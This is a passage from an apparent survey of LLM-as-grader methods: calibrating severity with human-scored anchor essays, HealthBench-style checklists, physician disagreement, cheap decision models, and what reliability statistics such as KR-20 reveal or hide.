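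It is less clear that the four criteria produced the gain. Scores for topicality alone ranked the systems just as well, with a tau of 0.955 against 0.952 for all four on Llama 3 8B, so part of the gain may come from asking a more specific question. Only 39% of the grades for single passages matched the human grade exactly, and when the two grades differed by two or more levels, the model was too lenient 92% of the time. This leniency affected all the search systems, so it hardly changed their order. The method took over five times as long as the single prompt on Llama 3 8B.

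Huynh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting the grade into criteria. On one essay task with a long, complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five criteria than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, with simpler rubrics, it agreed less well on six of the eight criteria than on the overall score. On following instructions, its tau with people was 0.54 for the overall score and 0.46 for the yes-or-no questions, even when they were asked in separate calls. Yes-or-no answers produce many ties, which can lower tau, so this comparison may exaggerate the loss. Splitting seems most useful when the overall question is complicated or the model is small.

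### Correcting severity with essays that people have scored

Calibration corrects a grader's tendency to score too harshly or too leniently, which separate calls and finer criteria do not. People and the grader score the same sample of answers, called anchors, and the difference between their scores is used to adjust the grader's later scores. The simplest adjustment is a mean offset, which adds the average difference on the anchors (human score minus grader score) to each later score.

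| Essay | People | Grader | Grader plus offset | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 440 | 560 | +120 |
| B | 680 | 440 | 560 | −120 |
| C | 680 | 560 | 680 | 0 |

The grader scores the three essays 0, 240 and 120 points lower than people do, an average of 120, so the offset adds 120 to every score. This reduces the typical error from 155 to 98 points. But essays A and B still get the same score, although people scored them 240 points apart, and essay B still fails if the pass mark is 600.

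Sunkavalli tried several adjustments on the Brazilian essays and tested each one on 400 essays not used for calibration. The errors in the table are averages over the graders.

| Adjustment | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

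Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the grader's scores, while equipercentile equating replaces each score with the human score at the same rank. Ten anchors are enough for most of the improvement, and the difference between the offset and linear equating could be due to chance.

The errors stop falling at around 154 because an adjustment of this kind can't improve the grader's correlation with people. If the human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation is $r$, the best straight-line adjustment leaves a typical error of

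$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Sunkavalli's figures imply a $\sigma$ of about 180 points, and the average correlation was about 0.52, so the formula gives a typical error of 154. The graders contributed little, since giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of 180, which is better than the uncalibrated graders and only 26 points worse than the best calibrated result. Part of the remaining error comes from the human scores, which were taken from essay-correction websites that don't say who marked each essay.

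#### Why a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side

Even after calibration, many essays end up on the wrong side of a pass mark. With the mark at 600 and human scores as the reference, Nova Lite's uncalibrated scores wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a mean offset based on 100 anchors, they wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% were still misclassified.

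Nova Lite's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, and adding an offset doesn't change that. If both sets of scores followed bell curves and the pass mark was in the middle, the two scores would fall on opposite sides of it for about 34% of essays. The offset balances the two kinds of mistake but doesn't identify the essays the grader misjudged. Two trained raters can agree much more often, and on one set of English essays only 4% passed with one rater and failed with the other.

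An offset calculated for one set of criteria or one rubric may also be wrong for another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a medical language model, used Gemma 4 31B in place of GPT-4.1 to grade answers to medical questions. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on general ones, so no single offset could align the two graders. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the ranking of graders by severity (tau 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (tau 0.56).

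More elaborate methods adjust to each rater. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes LLM-Rubric, which trains a small network to predict a particular person's judgment from the grader's probabilities on every criterion. This uses the differences between people instead of averaging them away.

#### New versions need new calibrations

A calibration applies only to the version of the grader it was made for. On the Brazilian essays, the mean offset for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was +56, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher. A school that kept the old offset after the update would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even though their writing had not changed. Recalibrating on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, although a single recalibration was typically off by about 7 points.

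To find out whether an update matters, a team can have both versions score the same anchor essays and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test would detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, required about 100 essays. The team needs to keep the old version's scores because that version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the study.

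### Replacing the scale with a checklist

A grader using a 1 to 5 scale has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, whereas a checklist leaves much of that decision to the person who writes its items. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote yes-or-no items for each conversation and gave them points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A grader checks each item, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

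Suppose someone writes, "My father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. What should we do?" An invented checklist in this style might have four items.

| Item | Points | Ambulance answer | Waiting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the father should not drive | 5 | No | Yes |
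| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15 of 20, or 75% | 2 of 20, or 10% |

Suppose two answers advise someone whose companion may be having a heart attack. One says, "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack." The other says, "This could be a heart attack, so he shouldn't drive. Wait an hour and call a doctor if it still hurts." A grader who scored informativeness from 1 to 5 might prefer the second answer because it gives more advice. A checklist can deduct points for the dangerous advice to wait, and its author can see where each answer lost points. Designers can also label checklist items by criterion, such as accuracy or completeness, and total the points for each criterion separately.

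Checklists multiply the number of judgments a grader has to make. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's method to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results. GPT-4.1 checked each of the 41,180 items, usually about a dozen per answer, in a separate request.

#### How well graders match doctors on HealthBench

OpenAI tested its grader on 34 items that each apply to many conversations. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 combinations of an answer and an item. They marked the item "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would often agree with them. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, on which such a grader would score only about 0.44.

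GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 of the combinations and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.672 for a physician judged against the other physicians. But *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, found that graders reached 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original English cases, lower than the physicians' agreement with one another, 0.728.

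Graders therefore come close to matching a single doctor, but doctors often disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that doctors split on 22.5% of the combinations of answer and criterion. Few splits came from some doctors being stricter than others, since differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

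Some splits between graders may be avoidable. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would remove few of the splits.

Other, limited evidence suggests that checklists help graders. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade medical students' practice interviews. On a checklist of what the student should do, its intraclass correlation with people was 0.41 over 67 interviews, and 0.85 when the exercise consisted only of talking to the patient. On fluency, two people rating the same interview didn't agree with each other (−0.13), but that figure comes from only 12 interviews.

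*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) scored students' written answers on 103 criteria, many of them yes-or-no. Replacing one human rater with a language model did not lower agreement between raters on 91 of the criteria. Since the best setup differed between tasks, the study recommends checking each task and criterion against human ratings before use.

#### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist of separate items measures little about the text as a whole. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) uses answers to science questions assembled from ready-made sentences, with a ten-item checklist for each question. In one answer about refrigerators, the statement that the cycle repeats continuously comes before the explanation of how the refrigerant condenses and absorbs heat. The answer includes five of the ten facts, so it would get five points whatever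 order they were in. A designer could add an item such as "explains the steps in a sensible order", but checking that item takes the same judgment as scoring logicality.

Checklists also miss faults that their authors did not foresee. A third reply to the question about chest pain might say, "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack, so he shouldn't drive. Meanwhile, give him some of your own heart pills." It would earn all 20 points because no item covers sharing medicine. A doctor scoring accuracy on a scale would probably notice the dangerous advice.

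The points given to each item are also a judgment. No fact establishes that a warning against driving is worth exactly half as much as calling an ambulance. In the data that Huynh and colleagues used, the same experts gave each answer an overall score and answered the yes-or-no questions about it. The tau between their overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only a little over 0.5, so counting every item equally ranks the answers differently from the experts' overall scores.

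A yes-or-no format does not make an item objective either. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's general items. By majority vote, the models classified 70% of the items as requiring a value judgment, such as whether advice was appropriate, rather than a check of fact or procedure. *Agreement Without Alignment* split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and had a language model look for any that a simple program could check, but the model found none.

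### Cheaper graders and second opinions

Separate calls and checklists both require more verdicts, which makes cheap graders attractive. A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, such as "met" and "not met", and writes no text. It can judge a whole checklist in one request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three inexpensive graders.

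Grading all nine sets with Jev cost about 6 cents and took 29 seconds. Luna cost 29 times as much and Gemini 325 times as much, and both took about 15 minutes. In 27 comparisons with graders that scored one criterion at a time, Jev matched people significantly more often in four and significantly less often in four. Decider did better in eight and worse in five, but HelpSteer2, one of the sets where it did well, was part of its training data.

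A decision model's probabilities also show which verdicts are doubtful, so a team could keep the confident ones and send the rest to a stronger grader. In simulations, this matched the best of the three language models on most sets for less than half the cost. But agreement with people's verdicts hardly improved. The largest gain over the best single grader was 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results. Taking the median verdict of the three language models did no better.

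A second grader helps only if it is right where the first is wrong, and using a grader of a different design did not achieve this because the graders shared errors. On the scaled criteria, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of the errors about which Jev was most confident, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The human scores may account for some of these shared errors, because the people followed conventions that the graders' instructions did not mention.

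### What to report about a grader

Since no remedy removes every error, readers of a benchmark need to know which errors remain. Researchers sometimes report internal consistency, which measures how far the items on a checklist rank answers in the same order. It is tempting because it needs no correct verdicts. For yes-or-no items, the usual statistic is KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

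Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that get a "yes" on item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' totals. Suppose a grader ticks all ten items for every long answer and none for every short one. If half the answers are long, each $p_j$ is 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and the variance is 25, so KR-20 is $\frac{10}{9}(1 - 0.1) = 1$, the highest possible value, even though the grader checked no facts. Halo can also raise KR-20, because a grader that rates an answer highly overall tends to tick more of its items.

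A perfect grader can also get a low KR-20, because KR-20 depends mostly on the set of answers being graded. Zhu built the science answers from known sentences, so the correct verdict on every item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with Haiku's error rate of 4.7% could get anything from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

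Zhu recommends four lines in any report on a grader:

1. The size and makeup of the test set, including how much the correct totals vary.
2. Every reliability statistic beside the value that the correct verdicts would give.
3. A clear label for the dependability index, a statistic that people can mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions.
4. The rates of false accepts (ticking an item that the answer doesn't meet) and false rejects (refusing one that it does), overall and for each checklist line.

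Only the fourth line describes the grader directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it would pass too many answers. For example, it gave credit for a statement about an expansion valve, which the refrigerator answer never mentions. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a designer could remove many errors by rewriting a few lines.

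Other graders are too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three language models agreed with 89% to 98% of people's verdicts that a research plan failed an item, but with only 22% to 49% of their verdicts that it met one. Such false rejections penalize good answers, while false acceptances let weak ones pass. A grader may wrongly reject an answer because it refuses credit for an item that the answer meets only in part.

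Reports should also include how often the grader produced no usable verdict. Haiku's replies to 30 of Zhu's 210 answers did not contain ten readable verdicts. With a pass mark of five items, its pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the other 180 answers, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if those 30 count as wrong.

The fourth line requires correct verdicts, which most benchmarks must get from people. A team without such verdicts can still reword the grader's instructions several times and report how much the grader's verdicts change, though Zhu warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate. Sending the same prompt repeatedly measures only the random variation between replies, not the effect of wording.
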